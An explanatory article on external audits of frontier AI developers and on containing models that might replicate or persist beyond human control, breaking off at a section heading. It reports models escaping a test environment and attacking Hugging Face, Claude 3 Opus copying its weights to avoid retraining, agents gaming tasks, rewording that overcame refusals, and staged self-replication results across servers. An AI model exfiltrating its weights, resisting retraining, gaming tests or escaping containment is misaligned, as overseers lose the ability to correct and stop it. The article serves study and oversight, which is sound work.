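# Government audits of frontier AI models, and containment plans for systems that could replicate or persist without human control

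## Why an AI model can be hard to withdraw

In an audit of a frontier AI model, someone outside the company that built it checks whether the company's safety claims and practices meet a set standard, working partly from information that the public does not see. A containment plan sets out how to keep an AI system within fixed limits, or stop it from spreading if it gets past them. Governments are considering both for the most capable models, and some already require parts of them. The two topics belong together because of what a model physically is and how little is needed to keep one running after its maker wants it stopped.

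### Models, weights and agents

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code. A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the best available at the time. Because that standard changes as models improve, lawmakers use numerical thresholds. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would let the government order a shutdown, covers systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, but only if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

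Developers train an AI model by feeding huge amounts of text, images or sound through a network of simple connected units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, explains that the model's weights are these strengths, stored as numbers. The finished model's abilities come from its weights rather than from instructions someone wrote. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of its chips and uses them to do arithmetic on what the user has typed. Anyone who has the weights, some fairly standard software and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or a connection to the developer.

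Copying a model's weights costs far less than producing them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of these two publicly released models, which has about 117 billion weights, took 2.1 million hours on high-end AI chips, or roughly 240 years for a single chip. The finished file is 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and the model runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs a machine with only 16 gigabytes. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a newer model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop. The strongest models are probably far larger than any of these and would need many chips working together, so a person who obtained one would still have to find a data centre or rent part of one.

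A model by itself only produces output. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions on its own, such as creating files, using websites, running programs and handing work to other agents. The systems an agent can reach therefore matter as much as its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues contrast a customer-service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud computing (computers rented over the internet). The second system could in principle start up new machines or send model weights off-site, while the chatbot could do neither.

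### Three places a model can be

Whether anyone can withdraw an AI model depends on where its weights are, because a copy works exactly as well as the original and recovering one copy does not remove the others. Cars and drugs are easier to recall. A carmaker knows how many cars it built, each has its own number, and each is in one place at a time. When a drug company recalls a batch of pills, pharmacies take the packets off the shelf. These recalls are never complete, since some owners ignore the letter and some packets stay in people's homes, but the number of cars does not grow and the remaining pills run out or expire.

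The weights of most leading American models stay on computers that the developer owns or rents. Users send in requests over the internet, and the developer can quickly stop answering them. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the company suspended access for every customer because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

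If a model's weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer can stop the model, a government can order the developer to stop it, and a cloud company that rents out the machines could presumably cut them off. All of this assumes that the developer has kept a working means of stopping its own system. In July 2026, the office of Congressman Ted Lieu pointed out in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* that nothing required the developers of powerful models to have one. Stopping the model also does not undo what it has done. It can still act on other people's computers through the internet, and if it has changed a password or installed a program there, that change remains after the shutdown.

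**Published for anyone to download.** With an open-weight model the developer gives the weights away. It has reasons to: outside researchers can study the model, and users can run it without sending private data to anyone. But the decision is final. OpenAI's own document warns that a determined attacker could retrain the released models for harm, and that the company could then neither add protections nor "revoke access". NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, adds that such a developer also loses sight of what users do with the model. While OpenAI was still delaying the release for more safety tests, one of its research leaders, Aidan Clark, gave the reason in five words, which The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported: "This one can't be deprecated." (To deprecate software is to retire it.)

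Once an open-weight model is published, no one can stop every copy. Each holder of a copy can delete it, and websites that host models can take one down. Bengio and colleagues judge that a takedown puts off many casual users, though a motivated person will find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. It also cannot rely on the refusals it trained into the model, because users can remove these by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of their own choosing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) names this weakness and the impossibility of recall as the two risks that current rules are not equipped to handle. A government that wants to block an open-weight model therefore has to act before publication, a step that dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*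 would reserve for serious dangers that no other rule could prevent in time.

An AI model can be hard to withdraw if a copy is running, without the developer's consent, on a machine the developer does not control. Someone might steal or leak the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. The model might also replicate autonomously, which means setting up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. To do that, it would have to get hold of its weights, move them, obtain a computer able to run them, and keep the copy going. In at least one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could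 not yet reliably manage the other steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks, but that judgement does not cover models released since.

The developer can do little about a copy running on someone else's computer, because switching off its own machines does not stop it. The computer's owner, the cloud company, or a state with legal power over either can stop the copy, but they first have to know it is there. A thief would hide it, and would not face the commercial and legal pressures that make an ordinary company careful. A system that had replicated by itself might have nobody in charge of it, and could start a new copy for each one that somebody found. However, a model that needs many expensive chips can be hidden in fewer places than one that fits on a laptop.

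The second and third situations can occur together. Anyone can build an agent on published weights, and if that agent began to copy itself, the model's developer would never have had control over it.

### Loss of control and the two senses of containment

Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The AI Kill Switch Act sets a much lower bar. Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario exists whenever a covered system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that subverts a monitoring mechanism or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. A system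 that disabled a monitor and was shut down a minute later would therefore meet the bill's definition but not the one used by Bengio and colleagues. A stolen model that obeys the thief is a different problem, because the developer has lost control of it but someone else has gained it.

The scientists' definition has three conditions. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have some tendency to do so (because someone instructed it to, or because training gave it unintended aims), and people must have deployed it with the access and permissions it needs to act. A developer can work on any of the three, but it can most directly change the system's access and permissions, and much of containment consists of limiting them.

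Containment has two senses here. Before an escape, it means keeping a system inside set limits, usually in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where the system has, for example, no internet access and can open only certain files. The developer owns the equipment, sets the rules and can watch what happens. After an escape, containment means keeping the system from spreading further. This involves finding the copies, getting the owners of the machines to shut them down, closing the accounts the system uses, and warning those it might attack. That work falls to many parties, some of them in other countries, who may never have dealt with one another. A company can be very good at keeping a system in a sandbox and still have no plan for an escape.

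### Evaluation, audit and inspection

People often use these three words loosely for any outside look at an AI company, but they name different activities.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its staff simulated an attacker by retraining a private copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, chemistry and hacking. The copy stayed below the level that the company classes as "High" capability. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, with advice on the method from outside safety experts. The advice added some scrutiny, but OpenAI was free to reject it, and the company listed which recommendations it had adopted and which it had not.

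An audit checks the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for hacking ability before its own staff may use it. An auditor would ask for the internal records and see whether the tests took place, whether they covered the version that staff used, and what managers did about the results. Evaluations supply part of the evidence for such a check.

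An inspection is a visit to check a particular fact in person. If a company reported that it had shut down a model under a government order, an official might go to the data centre and confirm that the machines had stopped running it. The AI Kill Switch Act lists audit and on-site inspection as separate ways for the government to verify such a shutdown.

### Why audits and containment plans go together

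An audit is most useful while the weights are only on the developer's computers. If auditors find a danger at that stage, the developer can retrain the model, restrict who uses it, improve security or decide not to release it. After the weights are published, the same finding would help people prepare, but nobody could recall the copies. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts audits with full access to the model among the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models, because they measure the risk in time to inform the decision to release.

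Audits will miss things. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until a model is deployed. A model could also be stolen before its audit is finished. Containment plans exist for these cases, and they need auditing too, because a company's statement that it could cut off a model within an hour should be checked like any other safety claim.

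Whether an AI model could be hard to withdraw was largely a theoretical question until the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026) noted similar reports from Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu's office called the danger "no longer theoretical" in its announcement.

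## What an audit would examine

In January 2026, six months before those incidents, Brundage and colleagues set out what an outside audit of a frontier AI developer should cover. Miles Brundage, the lead author, is a former policy chief at OpenAI, and according to Fortune (2026) the paper came out alongside the launch of his nonprofit institute, AVERI. Under the paper's definition, an auditor with secure access to unpublished information checks whether a company's statements about safety and security are true and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal is mainly for companies that keep their weights private, and only part of it applies to open-weight models.

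Audits of this kind did not yet exist when the paper appeared. Outside assessors mostly tested individual models and paid much less attention to how the developers made decisions.

### Four kinds of risk

The proposed scope covers risks that an auditor can trace to something a company did or failed to do. These include intentional misuse, where people use a model to cause harm, for example by attacking computer networks or committing fraud. Unintended behaviour is when a system does harm that its developer and users did not want, such as permanently deleting important files. Information security covers theft of weights or user data, and sabotage of the models. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems, including emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm.

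Brundage and colleagues classify loss of control as unintended behaviour. A system that resists shutdown may be pursuing a goal coherently, but nobody intended it to have that goal. Theft of weights falls under information security, but it can also leave a developer unable to stop a copy of the model, so an audit of containment has to cover both categories.

To check the list, the paper compares it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Every incident fitted the list except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. This suggests that the list covers familiar kinds of harm, but past incidents are little help in judging whether it would cover new kinds. The list leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI.

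### Why the whole company

For each kind of risk, auditors would study digital systems, computing hardware and governance. Digital systems are the models and the software around them, including security software. Hardware matters because chips that nobody can account for might be running a model the auditors don't know about. Governance covers who makes decisions, by what rules and under what pressures. It helps auditors decide how far to trust everything else, since a test report is less trustworthy if its writer's bonus depended on the release date.

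The argument for auditing the whole company is that a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one. An auditor may examine the best-behaved model while the company also runs test versions, customer-specific versions, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may examine the right model with the wrong settings, since a new tool or a weaker filter can change what the same weights do. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help carry it out as an agent working in many small steps. And a company may guard its public service well but store the weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the public service's safeguards.

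A product test is most likely to miss problems in internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deceiving their developers, argues this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless. Agents inside an AI company may also have access to code, computing power and other models that no customer would get. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation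 (ARI), therefore counts internal use as deployment. Audits triggered by product launches would also miss a company that released nothing.

Examining a whole company takes far longer than testing one model. The paper therefore divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at the lowest level supports conclusions about one system but very few about the rest of the company.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

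Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company carries it out would keep the risk down.

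A developer can easily pass on compliance and fail on adequacy. Suppose it promises that before public release it will test every new model for the ability to copy itself, and its records show that it always does. But its own staff use each model for three months beforehand, as an agent with access to the servers that hold the model's weights. The developer has kept its promise, but the plan is inadequate because it doesn't cover those three months, when the danger is greatest.

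Compliance reviews also favor companies that make vague commitments. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. The word "may" makes this optional, so Anthropic could skip it without breaking the commitment. A company that promised a great deal and fell slightly short would do worse in such a review than one that promised almost nothing, which is why the paper recommends commitments that specify what will happen and under which conditions.

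The outside reviews companies have offered mostly cover compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had committed to roughly yearly reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had committed to annual external audits of whether it followed its framework. OpenAI had promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not of whether it followed its framework as a whole. Even these limited reviews would help, because outsiders find the commitments hard to verify. The Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes this difficulty in *Second key update*, a summary of international expert findings.

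Adequacy is harder to judge because auditors need a standard to judge it against, and Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards. For now, an adequacy finding is largely expert opinion, and two competent auditors might disagree. ARI would have the government set minimum standards and keep the adequacy judgement for itself, since that judgement shapes the next round of rules. Private firms could eventually share the compliance work. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, requires companies that sign it to assess for themselves whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they are following them.

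### Inspecting for loss of control

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims about loss of control. There is no agreed, detailed list of what to inspect yet, but the kinds of evidence in the proposals suggest where auditors would spend their time.

The auditor would start with capability tests, including tests of whether a model could replicate by itself, and would rerun a sample of them as well as read the results. The auditor would then examine records of unexpected behaviour during training and use, such as incident reports, tickets, and messages between engineers who noticed something odd. If a company has trained several large models and has no such records, it probably has not looked carefully for unexpected behaviour.

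Monitoring coverage is the share of a model's activity that the company monitors, including the work of internal agents. It matters as much as how good the monitors are. If a monitor catches 99 per cent of the misbehaviour in the activity it covers, but covers only half of the activity, the company will miss about half of all misbehaviour.

An auditor would also want to know who may halt a training run, and whether an engineer on a night shift could do it without an executive's approval. It would help to know whether anyone has ever halted one, and how the company treated them afterwards. Shutdown drills show whether that authority works in practice. Finally, the auditor would examine the security of the weights: which people and AI agents can read or copy them, how much data can leave the building, and whether a large transfer would set off an alarm.

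### A worked example: stopping every copy within an hour

Suppose a developer claims that it can stop every running copy of a model within an hour. An auditor would first need to establish what the claim means. "Stop" could mean that the public service no longer responds to requests, or that no machine anywhere is running the model. The hour could begin when a monitor raises an alarm, or only once an executive has approved the shutdown.

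"Every running copy" is the hardest part of the claim to support. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, the company he runs, had put its models on classified government networks and in the national laboratories. Two months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for its models and could not see them once the Pentagon had deployed them. A developer in that position might truthfully claim that it can stop all the copies on its own machines, but not that it can stop every copy.

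With the wording agreed, the auditor would collect five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor does with it | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of running copies | Compares it with records of what each chip is doing | Busy chips that no listed copy explains |
| Access lists | Checks which people and agents can start a copy, move the weights or alter the shutdown software | An agent with permission to restart itself |
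| Timed drill | Chooses the moment without warning and times the shutdown | A copy still running after 60 minutes |
| Logs | Confirms the shutdown from separate records, such as network traffic | Gaps in the logs, or copies that came back later |
| Staff interviews | Asks people on duty, in private, what they would do and whose permission they would need | Night staff who cannot act until they reach an executive |

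The inventory comes first because nobody can shut down a copy they have forgotten about. If the chip records show 97,000 chips at work and the inventory accounts for 93,000, the auditor would ask about the other 4,000, which could run 500 unlisted copies of a model that needs eight chips. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. They warn that it is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to rely on what the company tells them.

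The drill would probably cover only a sample of copies, because few companies would cut off all their customers for a test, and a sample cannot show that every copy would stop. Suppose the auditor picks 300 copies at random from 10,000 and all of them stop. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but nearly 100 copies could still keep running. Failures also tend to cluster. If one data centre lost its connection to the shutdown system, every copy there would keep running, and a sample drawn from other sites would not reveal the problem.

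Logs can also show whether a job stopped during the drill has started again. The software that manages large groups of computers often restarts any job that ends unexpectedly, so the auditor should check again some time after the drill. Interviews may reveal obstacles that logs don't record, though Homewood and colleagues caution that employees sometimes hold back for fear of retaliation or legal trouble.

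A successful shutdown drill would support the developer's claim that it can stop every copy of the model, but would not prove it, since a single surviving copy would disprove the claim. In a proper opinion, the auditor might write that the developer stopped all 300 sampled copies in 41 minutes, at a time the auditor chose, and that the auditor found no unlisted copies in the four data centres examined. The auditor would also state that the opinion excludes copies on customers' machines, and give the assurance level and the version of the shutdown software in use. The auditor could not properly write that the developer "can stop the model". The opinion also could not cover a stolen copy, because it would not appear on any inventory.

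Even if the claim is true, it may not be good enough. The 60.8-gibibyte file that holds OpenAI's larger open-weight model would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under a minute. Unless something else prevents the weights from leaving, an hour gives a thief or a misbehaving agent plenty of time to send them elsewhere.

### How long a finding lasts

A drill's results reflect the company as it was that day. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. In the shutdown example, a new data centre, a new customer contract or an update to the restart software could each invalidate the result, even if the model's weights stayed the same. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (October 2026) described findings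 that applied to OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. Those findings did not establish how much the expanded system covered.

Under the proposed remedy, each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and a set of safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the finding would be downgraded or suspended until someone reviewed it. The difficulty is deciding which changes are material. If every small update counted, findings would lapse too quickly to be useful, but if very few did, customers and officials would rely on descriptions of a system that no longer existed. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed threshold.

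How often auditors should return depends on how quickly the subject of the audit changes. Periodic audits, once or twice a year, suit slow-moving matters such as safety culture and the rules for approving a release. They allow time for thorough work, but the company knows when the auditors are coming. Event-triggered audits follow a new training run, a release or a serious incident, so they focus effort where the risk has just changed. They depend on someone, often the company, reporting the event. ARI would also let a whistleblower's disclosure trigger an examination.

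Continuous auditing relies mostly on software that records changes and raises an alert when a system departs from what the auditors examined. This is the quickest way to detect a change, but the software only detects what somebody thought to measure. People can do some of this monitoring too. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A team with that access could notice changes that an annual visitor would miss.

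A sensible audit would mix these. For the shutdown claim, an auditor might interview staff once a year, repeat the drill after any major change to the data centres or their software, and have a program compare the inventory with the chip records every day. The EU code has a similar mixture for companies' own assessments. Signatories review their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner after certain incidents and changes. They also run lighter tests at set points in a model's development and monitor it after release.

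### Whether a broad scope becomes a checklist

An auditor who has to cover four kinds of risk across a company's software, hardware and management may end up checking only that procedures exist, without checking whether they work. A sample form from Homewood and colleagues shows how this could happen. The form is meant to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe) accurate after release. The reviewer answers yes or no to five questions, including whether the company has named two people to oversee the safety case and whether it holds a meeting after each release. A company could score five out of five even if those two people never have time to read the safety case.

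Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target start working towards it and lose sight of its purpose, and note that financial auditors have missed deep problems while following procedure. The speed of AI development makes this problem worse. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a long list of required tests could be out of date by the time auditors used it.

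They reply that an audit's goals should be fixed but its methods left to the auditor, who should be free to follow unexpected leads and attack safeguards as a real intruder would. No single audit has to cover everything, as long as the audits together do. Narrowing the scope would also leave gaps. For example, the US government's assessment under a June 2026 executive order measures only what models can do in cyberspace, and the Federation of American Scientists criticises it in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Even an excellent test of this kind could still fail to show whether the developer was able to shut its model down.

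The shutdown example partly supports this reply. A company can answer "Do you have a shutdown procedure?" with a document, whereas an unannounced drill measures how many minutes a shutdown takes and may identify copies that kept running. Broad audits are less likely to turn into paperwork if they test results this way. But the more an audit depends on the auditor's judgement, the more a company gains by choosing a lenient auditor, and the paper concedes that flexible standards encourage companies to do this.

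## Testing whether a model could replicate or persist by itself

A shutdown drill covers the copies of a model that a company knows about. A sufficiently capable model could make copies that nobody has listed, and UK AISI has tested frontier models for this ability since 2023. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts copying as replication only if it includes both the weights and the software around them and produces a working replica.

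### What evaluators measure

Evaluators usually divide replication and persistence into four abilities and test each separately. To test whether an agent can acquire computing power and the money to pay for it, they measure whether it can obtain a machine it can use. For copying the model's weights, they check whether a complete copy ends up outside a boundary they have set. They can check that a new copy works by seeing whether it answers a question. Finally, they check whether the copy keeps running, for example after a restart or an attempt to remove it.

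An agent built on an open-weight model can download the model's weights like anyone else. A closed model's weights are probably among its developer's best-guarded files, so testing whether an agent can obtain them partly tests the developer's security, and the result can change when that security changes.

Testing the four parts separately shows where a model fails, and evaluators don't have to build a complete self-copying program. These tests cannot show whether the model would complete all four parts in a row.

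### The tests of 2025

RepliBench, which UK AISI published in April 2025, follows this four-part division. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 20 families of tasks, scored separately and never run as one sequence. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts at a task would reach 50 per cent.

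Bengio and colleagues reproduce AISI's scores for the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were less even. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI adds that the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

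In March 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported testing self-copying as a single task. The agent had to produce a second system that worked like the first, ran separately from it and stayed running. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and the paper's title describes this as self-replication "with no human intervention".

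Critics of the team's experiments objected that the set-up left out most of what would make replication difficult. The agent already had access to the machine it was copying itself to, and nobody was guarding the weights. The agent only had to copy files, start programs and fix errors, which is ordinary computer administration. Doing this takes real ability, but an administrator could automate much of it with a script.

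Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated both studies for how well they measured what they set out to measure. They counted the Fudan study as weak evidence that models could replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they could not, so they classed the ability as "speculative". The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a model can be good at installing itself on a machine it already controls and still be unable to get hold of a new one. Neither study showed a model replicating over a long period against realistic obstacles.

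The International AI Safety Report reached a similar view in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues found that models could not reliably complete key steps, and that agents lost track of their progress on long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They described the gap between the laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence as large.

### Why one hard step matters

A model's chance of replicating can depend heavily on its weakest ability, as some hypothetical figures illustrate. Suppose replication takes five steps, and a model succeeds at each of them 80 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing all five in a single attempt is 33 per cent (0.8⁵), and its chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts is 98 per cent. If its success rate on one step drops to 5 per cent and the other four stay at 80, those chances fall to 2 per cent and 19 per cent.

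Real attempts are not independent. An identity check that stops an agent for lacking a passport will probably stop it in all ten attempts, so the chance of at least one success may stay close to 2 per cent. Retrying a step within one attempt can also help the agent. If it can try the step that has a 5 per cent chance of success ten times, and those tries are independent, it gets through about 40 per cent of the time, which raises the chance that the whole attempt succeeds from 2 to 16 per cent. An evaluator therefore needs to know why a step failed as well as how often.

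Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server, install an AI model there and get it working. Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model. The table shows the share of attempts that reached each stage, excluding those in which the model refused the task.

| Stage reached | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
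|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights to it | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the copy | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| The copy answered requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

The last stage was the main obstacle for Opus 4.5, as only 6 of the 26 copies it started ever answered. For Opus 4.6, 85 per cent of the copies it started answered. If Opus 4.5 had matched that figure and improved at nothing else, its overall success rate would have risen from 16 to about 60 per cent. A model with a low overall success rate can therefore be one improvement away from a high one, which is a good reason for auditors to ask for the results of each step.

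### What models could do by late 2026

In one run of the same experiments, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, on a machine in Canada and gave it one prompt. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human intervention, and in 2 hours and 41 minutes the model had spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers then ended the run. In their ordinary trials, the same model produced a working copy in 33 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse.

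These were easy targets. Each server had one planted weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add, and the prompt named the server to attack. Every target also had chips that could run the model, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable, but they did not test that step. The agents also did not have to earn money or rent a machine.

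Smaller models could run on more machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked at cheap internet-connected devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly. In a separate test, the researchers asked agents to spread through a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

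Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. He is right that the test provides no evidence on whether a model would start spreading uninstructed or could break into a protected machine. It does provide some evidence on whether a model can install itself on an unfamiliar device and move on to the next one. But there were only five trials, and four successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38 to 96 per cent.

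As of early December 2026, some models can copy a working AI system from one machine to another without help if someone tells them to, the machines are poorly protected and the hardware is suitable. This is more than the February report said they could do. None of these tests shows a model finding its own targets, paying its own costs and keeping its copies running for weeks while people try to remove them. The tests may also understate current ability, since Anthropic has released stronger models than Opus 4.6.

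Developers' rules give less weight to autonomous replication than they once did. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety framework first listed it as a reason to apply stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model may be released. A compliance review of either company might therefore reveal little about replication.

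METR has looked at the risk that agents will start unauthorised work on a developer's own computers. In February and March 2026 it assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the results, METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments". An agent could do this without obtaining its weights or leaving the developer's computers, so a low score on replication tests would not rule it out.

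### From one copy to a population

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, describes how a few stray copies of a model, each a nuisance by itself, might become a large population. First, a capable model gets outside its developer's control, perhaps through theft or publication, and either someone starts it running as an agent or it starts itself. The agents then earn or steal money, use it to get more computing power, and start more copies. They hide from the authorities by spreading out over many places. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, they could eventually do as much work as millions of people.

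To persist, agents that don't steal their computing power must earn, on average, at least what each copy costs to run, and more if the population is to grow. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a single chip able to run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would need to earn roughly $24 to $48 a day. Many people earn that online, but an agent would have to do it without a legal identity, while competing with agents whose owners can open bank accounts. The price of routine work would also presumably fall as more agents offered to do it. Fraud would avoid some of these difficulties but would attract police attention.

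METR found no decisive barrier to replication on a large scale, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will happen, and METR's own researchers disagreed about how much the threat mattered. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR gave lower priority to a separate test threshold for this threat than to measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt. A practical argument for this choice is that an agent that could run a profitable business for months, unsupervised and under police pressure, would already have shown most of the skills in the scenario. But general autonomy tests would not show whether a particular developer's weights could get out.

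### Ability and inclination

All the scores above measure whether a model can replicate when asked. Researchers usually call its inclination to try without being asked "propensity". AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the success rate rose to 60 per cent.

Other researchers have set up test conditions that lead models to attempt replication. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a harsher version, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service that the agent is responsible for. In such a test, the agent may copy itself simply to do its job, without any wish to survive. The result still matters to whoever runs the servers,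 because the extra copies would exist whatever the reason.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, then gave it an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere. It did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the comparison condition. The model's inclination to copy its weights therefore depended heavily on the situation, and an evaluator who tested only ordinary conditions would have concluded that it almost never does so.

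METR's evidence suggests a more mundane motive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* recounts that agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks, because training had rewarded them for appearing to solve a problem by any means they could find. Such an agent might take extra computing power only to finish its work.

Someone who deliberately launches a self-copying agent needs only a model that can replicate and does not refuse, whether or not it is inclined to replicate by itself. Refusals may not stop such a person, since Air and colleagues found that rewording the request sometimes overcame them.

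### Why a model might fail a test it could pass

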